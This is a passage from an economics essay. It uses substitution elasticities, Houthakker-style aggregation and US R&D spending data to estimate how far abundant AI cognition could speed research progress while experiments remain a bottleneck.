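| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | none |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | none |
| 2 | 6.4 | none |

At ε = 1, overall progress has no ceiling as cognition grows without limit, but a small thought-only field can need an enormous amount of cognition to raise overall progress much. Here, even a millionfold acceleration of that field would only double it. Conversely, a ceiling can be too high to matter. If the thought-only field had a weight of 25% and ε were 0.9, the ceiling would be about 13 times the progress of the experimental fields.

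The distinction between no experiments and very few is similar. A field that needed one experiment per million advances would have a ceiling of 100 million units in the three-field example, which is technically a limit but too high to matter in practice. So it matters less whether some field needs no experiments at all than how low experimental needs can go, and how many worthwhile projects have needs that low.

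### Houthakker and the long tail of projects

Houthakker's 1955 result, that units that cannot substitute can add up to a whole with an elasticity of 1, concerns this low end. Brown (1980) goes through the derivation in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*. Each firm uses labour and capital in fixed proportions and operates only if its sales cover its wages. When the wage falls, firms that use labour less efficiently can start up, so the industry employs more labour per unit of capital although no firm has changed its methods. Houthakker derived the industry's production function by adding up the output and employment of all operating firms at a given wage, then eliminating the wage from the two totals. If capacity follows a Pareto distribution across levels of labour efficiency, the result is Cobb–Douglas.

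A Pareto distribution has a long tail that thins out slowly. Incomes at the top are the standard example.

The same reasoning works for research projects. Suppose each possible project yields one unit of advance and needs x experiments and c units of cognition, with no substitution between them. In the simplest case, projects are spread evenly over all combinations of x and c, with density A. For any given c, the number of projects that yield more than t advances per experiment is then proportional to 1/t, which is a Pareto tail.

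If an experiment costs p, a unit of cognition costs q and an advance is worth 1, a project is worth doing when p·x + q·c is at most 1. These projects fill a triangle with sides 1/p and 1/q, so their number is

Y = A/(2pq).

The average point of such a triangle lies a third of the way along each side. The projects therefore use E = Y/(3p) experiments and C = Y/(3q) units of cognition in total. Replacing the prices with these quantities gives

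Y³ = 4.5·A·E·C.

The aggregate production function is Cobb–Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Spending on experiments equals spending on cognition, whatever the prices. There is no ceiling, although no single project can replace any part of an experiment with thinking.

If cognition increases a hundredfold and the number of experiments stays the same, progress rises 4.6-fold. Researchers achieve this by dropping projects that need many experiments and taking up projects that used to require too much thought. The maximum number of experiments a worthwhile project can use falls to about a fifth of its old level, while the maximum amount of cognition rises about 22-fold.

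Research behaves like this only if there are always projects that need even fewer experiments, down to almost none. There must also be enough projects at every level, including many that take enormous amounts of thinking. And the advances must be interchangeable, like the output of Houthakker's firms, which all make the same product, because the calculation only counts them. If a theorem can't substitute for a medical treatment, a long tail of theorems won't produce an elasticity of 1 in a measure of progress that includes health.

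The model assumes that each unit has a limited capacity, so expanding means turning to worse units. In the example, doubling both inputs therefore raises progress by only 59%. This assumption suits research better than industry, because a firm could build a second copy of its best plant, but researchers can usefully make a given discovery only once.

### Levhari and the end of the tail

Growiec (2008), in *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, summarises a 1968 note by David Levhari. Levhari showed that in Houthakker's setting a Pareto distribution, and only a Pareto distribution, gives a Cobb–Douglas aggregate production function. He then worked out which distribution would give a CES aggregate with some other elasticity, again from units that can't substitute between inputs at all.

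In the formula that Growiec reproduces, an elasticity below 1 means that the distribution of needs across units starts at a positive minimum. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an experiment share of 0.5, that minimum is half of today's average need. Unlimited cognition can then at most double progress, which is the same ceiling as for a single field with those values.

It's hard to tell from current data whether a tail has such a minimum. Take the evenly spread projects again, but suppose that no project needs fewer than m experiments, where m is a fraction of today's average. With experiments fixed and cognition measured relative to today, the same steps give

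Y³ = C·(1 − m·Y)/(1 − m).

| Cognition | Progress if the tail never ends | Progress if it ends at a tenth of today's average need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 | 10 |

A tenfold increase in cognition produces almost the same progress whether the elasticity is about 1 or low enough to cap the total gain at tenfold. Someone who observed research only over that range could reasonably conclude that the elasticity was about 1, and would then predict a hundredfold gain from a millionfold increase even if the true limit was tenfold.

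Oberfield and Raval responded to Levhari's point by measuring how plants differ instead of assuming a distribution. This method works for the elasticity at one moment, but it reveals little about the far tail, where few plants operate today. A researcher who measured existing research projects the same way would have the same problem. Funders have had little reason to pay for projects that take ten thousand years of thinking and almost no experiments, so hardly any exist.

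### New methods for the same projects

Researchers can change which projects they do, as in the earlier sections, but they can also look for new ways of doing the same project. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Charles Jones, 2004) models this kind of search for capital and labour. (The Jones cited in earlier sections is Benjamin Jones.) Each method in the model is rigid, but a firm can choose among all the methods that anyone has discovered.

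In terms of research, method i turns E experiments and C units of cognition into min(b_i·E, a_i·C) advances. Suppose that a_i and b_i come from independent Pareto distributions with exponents g and h. The chance that a given method yields more than y advances is then proportional to

E^h · C^g · y^(−(g + h)).

After N attempts to find new methods, the expected yield of the best one is proportional to

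(N · E^h · C^g)^(1/(g + h)),

which is Cobb–Douglas again. A lucky draw with a high b is a method that gets a lot out of each experiment, and a Pareto distribution keeps supplying them.

Charles Jones also simulated a version in which each method allows some substitution, with an elasticity of 0.5. In a thousand runs, each with about 500 methods, the exponent on capital was 0.325, very close to the one-third that the theory predicts, so the elasticity of the individual methods barely affected the result.

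But each run used a capital-to-labour ratio within the range that the discovered methods covered. Outside such a range, there is no better method to switch to. For any finite list of rigid methods, progress can't exceed E times the highest b on the list, however much cognition there is. The ceiling disappears only if researchers keep finding methods with a higher b. Amodei hopes that intelligence will yield ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, which would be methods of this kind.

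The elasticity also depends on the shape of the tail. Growiec shows that in Charles Jones's setting, the whole is CES only if the distributions are Weibull, a family with thinner tails than the Pareto. If a and b follow exponential distributions, which belong to that family, and methods are rigid, the elasticity of the whole is 0.5. Freedom to choose among methods is therefore not enough to raise the elasticity to 1. Oberfield and Raval's version of the argument, in which innovation raises the elasticity but not to 1, is the more cautious guide.

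Charles Jones explains the difference with heights and incomes. If people are drawn at random and the tallest so far is recorded, the chance that a new record beats the old one by more than 5% shrinks as the record rises, since nobody is ten feet tall. For high incomes, this chance stays roughly the same. Jones cites Samuel Kortum's result that steady exponential growth requires the distribution of ideas to have a tail like that of incomes, and that growth rates fade to zero if the tail is thinner.

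The evidence he collects favors long tails but isn't conclusive. A study of patents in Germany and the United States found that a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents well (those worth more than $500,000 or 100,000 Deutsche Marks). A lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, seemed to fit the full range better. Alfred Lotka noticed in 1926 that publications per scientist follow a Pareto distribution, and the pattern has since held in many disciplines. These findings are about the value of ideas or the output of people. They support a long tail of low-experiment methods only by analogy, because a patent's value doesn't show how many experiments its inventors needed.

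### Would the low-experiment projects run out?

One objection is that researchers will use up the tail of projects that need few experiments, because they will choose those projects once experiments are the bottleneck. An AI system that solves hundreds of mathematical problems in one batch might also get through the existing stock faster than people can pose new ones. Brown raises a related doubt about Houthakker's approach in industry, where the firms that enter may not have the same distribution of capacities as the firms that leave.

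The objection is weaker than it looks if it only means that the easy theoretical problems will go first. If nothing refills the list of evenly spread projects, the formula Y³ = 4.5·A·E·C applies to running totals instead of yearly amounts. With the same experiments and cognition every year, eight years of work would then produce only four times as much as the first year. More cognition could offset this slowdown without more experiments per year, but total cognition would have to grow with the square of the elapsed time, so the tenth year would need 19 times as much as the first. That is a lot for a human workforce, but perhaps not for AI. The remaining problems get harder to think about, but they don't need more experiments.

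The objection is stronger if the remaining hard theoretical problems are not worth solving. The tail would still contain plenty of projects, but each would add less to overall progress than the last. This would have the same effect on the ceiling as a low ε, and more cognition wouldn't help.

The supply of new theoretical problems also matters. Mathematicians can find new questions in old theorems without experiments. In biology, much of the work that needs no new experiments relies on existing measurements. Programs that predict protein shapes, for example, were trained on structures determined in laboratories. If each experiment makes only a limited number of such projects possible, the supply of projects grows in proportion to the number of experiments. Experiments then set a ceiling again, even though the projects themselves need no laboratory.

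The argument for an endless tail is fairly good for mathematics, which can generate its own questions, but much weaker for theory that depends on data. Unfortunately, data-dependent theory is the kind whose results are most likely to replace an experiment.

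## How much do research fields differ in their need for experiments?

Estimating the heterogeneity index, χ, requires each field's share of research spending and its experiment share. Official statistics include spending by field but not experiment shares. The closest measure they include is the split between labour and other costs.

### What research money pays for

Benjamin Jones, citing US and OECD sources, puts labour at about two thirds of R&D cost. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys companies and universities every year, and its recent figures show a similar share for companies. Of the $681 billion of domestic R&D that companies paid for in 2023, 66% went to wages, stock-based pay and temporary staff. Materials, equipment, leases and depreciation accounted for 12%.

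Wages made up 64% of universities' R&D spending in fiscal year 2024, excluding overheads and money passed on to other institutions. With those included, wages were 44% of the $118 billion total, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

If every non-labour dollar paid for experiments, the experiment share of research as a whole would be about a third. This is a poor estimate, with errors in both directions. Non-labour costs include things other than experiments, such as offices and software licences, but a lot of wages pay for running experiments. Technicians made up 39% of university R&D staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), almost as many as researchers, according to NCSES's *Imputed amounts for FTEs, by personnel function*. If technicians and support staff each cost half as much as a researcher, technicians take about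 28% of the wage bill. Counting their pay as a cost of experiments would raise the universities' experiment share from 36% to 54%. This is still rough, because some technicians write code and many researchers work mostly at the bench.

Equipment spending is available by field but is a worse measure. The table shows each field's equipment spending, taken from NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*, as a share of its total spending.

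| University field | Equipment as a share of R&D spending |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 8.3% |
| Physics | 7.7% |
| Engineering | 5.6% |
| Computer science | 4.1% |
| Biology | 3.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.8% |
| Health sciences | 1.3% |

By this measure, medicine needs fewer experiments than mathematics. Clinical trials are expensive, but the money goes mostly to nurses, doctors, drugs and record-keeping, which don't count as equipment. The mathematics figure is also uncertain, because NCSES estimated 49% of it for universities that didn't report it. NCSES's *Response summary for Question 13, capitalization thresholds* shows that most universities record an item as equipment only if it costs at least $5,000, so a laboratory full of cheap instruments can appear to have no equipment.

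### What the experiments are and what sets their pace

Costs also don't show whether more money would make experiments go faster. This differs a lot between fields.

| Field | Typical experiments | What sets their pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer searches for patterns and counterexamples | Computing time |
| Theoretical physics | Calculations and simulations, checked against other people's measurements | Computing time and the arrival of new data |
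| Computer science and software | Test runs and trials with users | Computing time and users' behaviour |
| Chemistry | Making compounds and measuring reactions | Money for staff, materials and instruments |
| Biomedicine | Cell cultures, animal studies and clinical trials | Living organisms, patients and regulation |
| Particle physics | Collisions in an accelerator | Money for construction, then machine time |
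| Engineering | Prototypes and safety tests | Money for building and testing, sometimes regulation |

Mathematicians also run experiments. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2022, when researchers used AI to analyse large data sets of elliptic curves, which are important in number theory. The plotted data formed unexpected wave-like bands, which the researchers named murmurations. Another example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes solutions to mathematical problems, tests them automatically and refines the best ones. On 67 problems, it mostly rediscovered the best-known solution, and in several cases it found a better one.

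Burtsev and colleagues write that experiments in mathematics and theoretical physics are "cheap, fast and digital". Researchers in experimental fields have to mix reagents, culture cells, wait for reactions and cope with noisy data. The article, a comment in *Nature*, gives no cost figures, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

A well-funded chemist can often buy a second instrument and run twice as many reactions, and an engineer can build several prototypes at once. Money helps less in biomedicine, where it can pay for more patients but can't make a disease progress faster. In particle physics, money can buy a bigger accelerator, but it takes years to build, and until then physicists have to share time on the existing machines. University statistics miss much of this cost because NCSES separately surveys federally funded research centres such as Fermilab, the main American laboratory for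 particle physics.

### Software, theory and the cost of AI thinking

Software developers need experiments to learn how people will use their products. These experiments can be a serious bottleneck even when they make up a small share of the cost, if projects have to happen in sequence. Suppose a company spends a year and $900,000 designing a product, then a year and $100,000 finding out whether users stick with it. The experiment share is 10% by cost and 50% by time. If the design work became free and instant, the same budget would pay for ten times as many projects, but each would still take a year. The company could run the projects side by side if they were independent. If each one depended on what users did with the last, the company would complete projects only twice as fast as before.

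Theory has a similar problem, because other organizations often pay for the experiments it uses. Suppose four theory groups each spend $1 million a year on salaries and all use data from an experiment that costs $4 million a year. Each group's accounts show no spending on experiments, but if each bore a quarter of the cost of the data, its experiment share would be 50%. Which figure is right depends on whether more theory would need more data. A new analysis of old measurements adds nothing to the cost of experiments, but a theory that makes predictions about unexplored energies can't be tested until a machine can reach them.

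Theorists can sometimes make progress without new data. Burtsev and colleagues give the example of special relativity, which Einstein developed after noticing a contradiction between classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. But Maxwell's equations rested on decades of laboratory work.

AI makes non-labour cost a less useful measure of experiments, because a mathematician's salary is a labour cost, while an AI subscription or a computing bill is a non-labour cost. If AI came to account for nine-tenths of what a mathematics department spends on thinking, the department's non-labour share would rise to 90% or more, even if it ran no more experiments. Future surveys could therefore show mathematics becoming more "experiment-intensive" as its need for people falls.

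The cost of computing also limits how abundant cognition can be. Data centres are expensive, but AI costs very little per question, as Jones (2026) points out in *AI in Research & Development*. Research problems can take far more computing than an ordinary question, though. A fixed supply of chips and electricity would limit progress even in pure mathematics, and that limit would rise in proportion to computing instead of experiments. Fields that rely on simulations would have to compete with AI systems for the same chips. The overlap between computing and experiments is especially large in AI research, because its experiments are computing runs.

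### An estimate of χ

The most useful cost data by industry are in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, which covers 2023. The table lists nine industries that account for 86% of the spending in that data set. Labour includes wages, stock-based pay and temporary staff, and the last column counts all other costs as spending on experiments.

| Industry | Share of the nine industries' spending | Non-labour share |
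|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 30.5% | 40% |
| R&D services in physical, engineering and life sciences | 26.4% | 44% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 15.9% | 34% |
| R&D services in biotechnology | 9.2% | 54% |
| Computer systems design | 5.8% | 21% |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 4.6% | 19% |
| Navigation, measuring and medical instruments | 4.1% | 46% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.9% | 50% |
| Software publishing | 0.7% | 18% |

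The weighted average of the non-labour shares is α = 0.398, and their weighted variance is 0.0074. The index is therefore

χ = 0.0074 / (0.398 × 0.602) ≈ 0.03.

This is less than a third of the average Oberfield and Raval found among plants within American manufacturing industries. With σ = 0.5, research as a whole would have an elasticity above 1 only if ε exceeded about 17, which is hard to believe for fields as different as oncology and number theory.

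The estimate is probably too low, for several reasons. One is that technicians' wages count as labour, and technicians are presumably more common in laboratories than in software companies. But even if 30% of wages in every industry except the two software ones paid for running experiments, χ would rise only to 0.04.

The weights matter more, because the industry table covers only the $86 billion of companies' 2023 R&D that customers and governments paid for. Companies paid for the other $635 billion of the $722 billion total themselves, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Leaving out that money is why aerospace's share is so large and software publishing's is so small. Software companies mostly develop their own products with their own money, so their true share of R&D must be well above the 6% or so in the table. The data are also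 incomplete, and more than half of the wage estimate for the two largest industries comes from adjustments for companies that didn't respond.

University data have better weights but no experiment shares, so the shares here are guesses. Suppose experiments make up 5% of costs in mathematics and statistics, 30% in computer science, 40% in psychology and the social sciences, 50% in engineering, and 60% in the physical, earth and life sciences. NCSES reports university spending on each of these fields in the same publication as its cost data. With those weights, χ is again about 0.03. The guessed shares differ widely, but life sciences receive 61% of the money in these fields, so most spending goes to fields with shares close to the average. Mathematics and statistics account for a third of the variance despite receiving only 1% of the money.

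Research needs also vary within broad fields. Physics includes both theorists and people who build detectors, and biology includes people who do no lab work. Splitting fields more finely can only raise χ. The next table adds two rough scenarios for all R&D. In the first, a quarter of spending goes to software, with an experiment share of 20%, and everything else has a share of 60%. The second also assumes that a fifth of the non-software spending goes to computational work with an experiment share of 10%. The rest of the non-software spending then has a share of 72.5%, which keeps the non-software average at 60%.

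| Assumptions | χ | σ_agg if σ = 0.5 and ε = 2 | ε needed for σ_agg above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine industries, non-labour shares | 0.031 | 0.55 | 17 |
| University fields, guessed shares | 0.034 | 0.55 | 15 |
| A quarter of R&D in software | 0.12 | 0.68 | 4.7 |
| Software plus computational work in other fields | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.1 |

A χ of about 0.1 seems a reasonable working value, but it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The estimate depends more on how finely one divides research than on exactly how much each laboratory spends on supplies. A finer division also requires different values of σ and ε, and ε is probably much higher between computational and laboratory biology than between biology and mathematics.

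Very little money goes to fields that need almost no experiments. Universities spent $1.2 billion on mathematics and statistics in fiscal year 2024, about 0.1% of total American R&D, which reached nearly $1 trillion that year according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. NCSES doesn't report theoretical physics separately. If it received a quarter of the money for university physics, including it would raise the share to about 0.2%, and adding all of university computer science would raise it to 0.6%. Commercial software is the only thought-intensive field with a large budget, but unlike the others, its developers have to wait for users to respond.

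Spending shares can understate how much research these fields could absorb. A mathematician costs little compared with a clinical trial, and cheap AI could expand mathematics many times over without much money. But σ_agg depends on today's spending, and a 0.2% share of the budget is too small to raise it noticeably.

### Does σ differ between fields too?

The calculations above all use σ = 0.5. The main support for that number across many fields is still a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. They treated research output as a combination of inputs, observed how the inputs varied, and estimated ρ separately for each field.

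The inputs were people. The median ρ of about −1 means that a team's result is close to the harmonic mean of its members' abilities, which lies near the ability of the weakest member. Two people who rate 1 and 9 would do about as well together as two people who each rate 1.8, although their plain average is 5. We can't infer from this whether better thinking can replace a laboratory measurement, because two mathematicians can hold each other back even if neither needs an experiment. The hundreds of fields probably include mathematics, in which case people complement each other even where experiments hardly matter.

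Jones argues in a footnote that the same analytic principles apply to machines. The statistical method does apply, but the result could still be different. σ between cognition and experiments might be 0.2 in a field where every idea needs a trial of fixed size, and above 1 in a field where good simulations can replace most tests.

Jones also argues more directly, though informally, from the history of computing. Computers have greatly sped up some kinds of thinking. He writes that a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy anything like that much faster. He concludes that ρ must be low. The example shows a strong bottleneck, but in economics that bottleneck may well be a lack of good questions or good data, and coming up with better questions is also cognitive work. If questions are the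 bottleneck, an AI system that could supply better ones would remove it, even though faster arithmetic did not.

A proper test would vary cognition and experiments separately. Jones suggests doing something similar with AI benchmarks, by varying the effort spent on each research task and measuring the effect on the outcome. PaperBench could be a starting point, since it breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. For laboratory science, funders could give some teams more AI assistance and others more bench time, then compare their results. The test would be most valuable in biomedicine, because the life sciences receive more than half of university research money and use a lot of both inputs. Their σ therefore affects σ_agg far more than the σ of mathematics or theoretical physics does.

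## Can advances in mathematics, software and theory stand in for experimental discoveries?

How much research as a whole gains from abundant thinking depends heavily on the between-field elasticity, ε, which can determine whether that gain has a ceiling. ε is also the least well measured quantity in the formula. Economists have estimated elasticities between rival factories, between industries and between members of research teams, but apparently not between fields of research. The evidence on ε is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from studies of the wider economy.

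### Two fields in Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones treats research as a long list of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a research team uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. In his model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The parameter θ represents the strength of the bottlenecks and plays the same role between tasks as ρ does between cognition and experiments.

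If machines become unlimitedly productive at everything they do, the field speeds up by a factor of

[r(1 − s)]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1).

Here s is the share of today's budget that goes to non-labour costs, and r is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still have to do. Jones takes s = 1/3 and θ = −1, which makes the exponent −2.

Suppose AI takes over 90% of human tasks in one field. The remaining tasks account for 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/15 of today's costs, so the field speeds up by a factor of 15² = 225. In another field, AI takes over only 25% of human tasks. The remaining tasks account for half of today's costs, so the field speeds up by a factor of 2² = 4.

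The squares appear for the same reason as in Jones's 2.25 example. The remaining tasks are a fifteenth of the old work, and the freed budget buys 15 times as much of them.

In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With the same parameters, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of today's human tasks, however good it is at the ones it can do. It is easy to imagine AI reaching that threshold in mathematics, but much harder in a field where people have to dose animals and follow patients.

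Two assumptions make the speed-ups of 225 and 4 generous estimates for experimental research. One is that money can buy more of the remaining work at today's prices. If the remaining work can't expand at all, for example because it consists of waiting for patients, the speed-ups fall to 15 and 2. Jones defends the assumption of constant prices by pointing out that research is only about 3% of the economy. That argument is reasonable for salaries but doesn't apply to waiting.

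The other assumption is that every machine becomes productive without limit, including microscopes and particle accelerators. Jones also considers a case in which AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks. Applying that to both fields leaves another sixth of today's costs as a bottleneck. The speed-up falls from 225 to 18 in the field that AI had almost completely automated, and from 4 to 2.25 in the other. The first field loses far more because the added sixth makes up most of its remaining bottleneck.

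### The double bottleneck

Slow tasks hold back a field, and slow fields can then hold back the economy. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". For productivity to accelerate tenfold, AI would therefore have to overcome bottlenecks in a large share of all research processes.

Jones doesn't put a number on this effect, but his two fields can illustrate it. Suppose they have equal weight in overall progress and receive equal budgets today. The table shows how much overall progress rises if their budgets stay fixed, and how much it rises if funders move money to wherever it does the most good, at constant prices.

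| ε | Overall progress, budgets fixed | Overall progress, budgets free to move | Fast field's share of the budget after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 times | 12 times | 12% |
| 1 | 30 times | 30 times | 50% |
| 2 | 72 times | 115 times | 98% |

The gain comes from moving money to the slow field when ε = 0.5 and to the fast field when ε = 2.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If the fast field has a weight of only 5% and budgets are fixed, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 4.2 for ε = 0.5, 4.9 for ε = 1 and 7 for ε = 2, all fairly close to the slow field's speed-up of 4. If funding can move between fields, the factor for ε = 2 rises to 15. A small field can therefore still make a large difference when its advances are good substitutes and funders are willing to reorganize research around it.

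### Baumol's cost disease

The classic argument for a low ε comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factories need ever fewer hours of work per product. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the sector that has improved least, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

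Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) built a model of AI around this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Growth in their model depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They combine all goods with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so when a good gets cheaper relative to the rest, its share of spending falls. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and a good that accounts for half of all spending becomes 100 times cheaper relative to the rest, its share falls to about 9%.

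In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that workers do shrinks toward zero, yet they receive about two-thirds of national income in the long run, because the few tasks left to them are the scarce ones. Similarly, experiments could become a tiny part of what researchers do and still absorb most of the money.

Aghion and colleagues assume, rather than estimate, an elasticity below 1. The history of farming, their main example of a shrinking sector, fits the assumption but doesn't prove it. Farming used to provide a large share of American jobs and now produces less than 1% of GDP. This decline may be partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, which would happen even if the relative price of food never changed. The equivalent in research would be a society that becomes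 less interested in theorems as it gets more of them.

### Numbers that are not quite ε

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, come closest to modelling the substitution of mathematics, software and theory for experimental discoveries. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. In their baseline the two sectors are complements, so output levels off as AI grows while the physical sector stays fixed. They call this "intelligence saturation".

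Their baseline elasticity is 0.6. They say no direct measurement exists, so they use Oberfield and Raval's estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. That is a sensible placeholder, but the results depend heavily on it. If both sectors have equal weight, unlimited intelligence can raise output to 2.8 times today's level with an elasticity of 0.6, and to 512 times with an elasticity of 0.9.

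Kording and Marinescu also collect historical evidence for saturation. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was doubling every two years or so. Medical research became less productive per researcher over the same period, despite the new computers. A lot of extra calculation can therefore have modest effects, but this evidence doesn't establish why, because a small weight for information technology would produce much the same pattern as a low elasticity.

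The same problem affects a popular example. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Suppose computing had a weight of 5% in the economy and everything else stayed the same. A 100-million-fold improvement would raise output by 5% if the elasticity were 0.5, by a factor of 2.5 if it were 1, and by a factor of about 250,000 if it were 2. The example is good evidence against an elasticity of 2, but we can't use it to distinguish 0.5 from 1 without much more careful accounting.

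Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) use a related model in which they set the elasticity between tasks below 1. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. If the same holds in research, AI that keeps getting better at proving theorems will do less for overall progress than AI that takes on work it can't do now. But the 87% figure depends on the assumed elasticity and on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated in which year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

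Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, gives the elasticity in Jones's work as 0.2 and argues that it stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, general-purpose robots would remove the constraint. This is fair for laboratory work that is slow because people do it by hand. Robots could run many more experiments, which would raise the ceiling proportionally whatever ε is. But some weak links in research were never human labour, such as the years a disease takes to progress.

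The table lists these values, together with those from earlier sections, and what each one describes.

| Elasticity | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Charles Jones, as given by Bayesian Investor | Substitution between tasks in the economy |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Young, as cited by Jones and Tonetti | Substitution between capital and labour |
| 0.5 | Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones | Substitution between people in a research team |
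| 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu | Physical and intelligence sectors, borrowed from capital and labour |
| About 1 | Oberfield and Raval | Demand for the products of different manufacturing industries |
| 2.2 | Kording and Marinescu, from trade data | Substitution between similar goods |
| 3 to 7 | Oberfield and Raval | Demand for the products of rival plants |

The low elasticities mostly describe inputs that people combine to make one thing, and the high ones describe products that compete for the same customers. Research fields can complement each other or substitute for each other. A statistician and a clinician contribute to the same trial, but a new vaccine may prevent the same deaths as a new drug. The estimate of about 1 is still the closest match for broad fields, although it covers only manufacturing.

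### Does uneven innovation slow the economy?

If ε is low, rapid progress in a few sectors should do little for the economy while others lag behind. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Bottlenecks*. They suggest that American productivity growth has been disappointing since the 1970s partly because innovation was concentrated in electronics and information technology.

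Electric cars illustrate their argument. As motors, software and other parts improved, batteries became the bottleneck. They were too heavy and slow to charge for a practical electric car. Lithium-ion batteries removed that bottleneck, and also made possible the small drones that now help with weather forecasting and building inspection.

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, using five-year periods. For each industry, they calculated its suppliers' average productivity growth and how much that growth varied between suppliers. They measured total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that more labour, capital and materials can't explain. Among industries with the same average supplier growth, those whose suppliers' growth varied more had slower productivity growth themselves. Doubling the variance was associated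 with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points lower.

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) calculate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if growth had remained as even across suppliers as it was in 1977–1987. In their 2023 draft, they put this hypothetical growth above that of the previous two decades, but in the abstract of the published version they put it close to that rate. The leading bottlenecks they list include pharmaceuticals and basic inorganic chemicals, which both depend heavily on laboratory work.

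A shock that hits suppliers and customers together could produce a misleading correlation. A partial check that uses innovation outside the United States as a source of variation gives similar results. The pattern also appears in patents, where technical fields that build on unevenly advancing fields produce fewer patents.

But the main result may depend on the data used. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, repeated the analysis with higher-quality but less detailed data and found that uneven innovation among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They also say that the original productivity data look very different from other datasets. However, correcting one set of anomalies strengthened the original result. They conclude that the harm from uneven innovation is an intriguing conjecture that falls "short of proven fact".

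Even if the finding is right, it doesn't imply an ε below 1. In the underlying model, suppliers' innovations count as complements whenever unevenness in their technology levels is harmful at a given average, which is true for any finite elasticity. With ε = 2, for example, two equally weighted inputs at levels 1 and 9 combine to 4, while two at level 5 combine to 5. Unevenness lowers the result even though inputs with an ε above 1 are usually called substitutes. The study therefore supports the existence of bottlenecks between industries but doesn't show whether they are strong enough to create a ceiling.

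Acemoglu and colleagues predict "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if lagging industries eventually speed up, though they call this forecast "perhaps even rash" in a passage quoted by Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. For research, this implies that a breakthrough in running experiments could let scientists put a lot of accumulated theory and software to use.

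### Several routes to the same goal

People usually want advances in a field for what they make possible, such as travelling safely, communicating or avoiding illness, and there may be several ways to achieve each of these. For example, better trauma surgery and better collision-avoidance software both reduce road deaths. ε between these two routes could be well above 1, even though the two fields have little in common. Tom Davidson makes a similar argument about AI research, which also relies on there being many routes to a goal.

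Whether this is enough depends on how many goals have a route that needs few experiments. Suppose that for some goals, funders can choose between a route that has become 225 times as fast and one that has become 4 times as fast, with equal spending on each today and an elasticity of substitution of 2 between them. The other goals have only the second route. Suppose also that different goals are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that money can move freely.

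| Share of goals with a fast route | Overall progress |
|---|---|
| None | 4 times |
| 50% | 11 times |
| 90% | 56 times |
| 100% | 115 times |

If the last 10% of goals have no fast route, about half of the possible gain is lost. As more goals get a fast route, the few without one become the bottleneck. Finding a software route to another communication problem therefore helps much less than finding the first one for dementia.

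New routes may also appear because the old ones have become relatively expensive. Coey (2025) argues that when one sector advances rapidly and another doesn't, people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for the slow sector's output. Baumol's own example of the string quartet shows how this can happen. Playing a quartet takes as long as ever, but most people who listen to quartets today hear recordings, which reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost. Coey concedes that it's a stretch to think code can literally replace houses.

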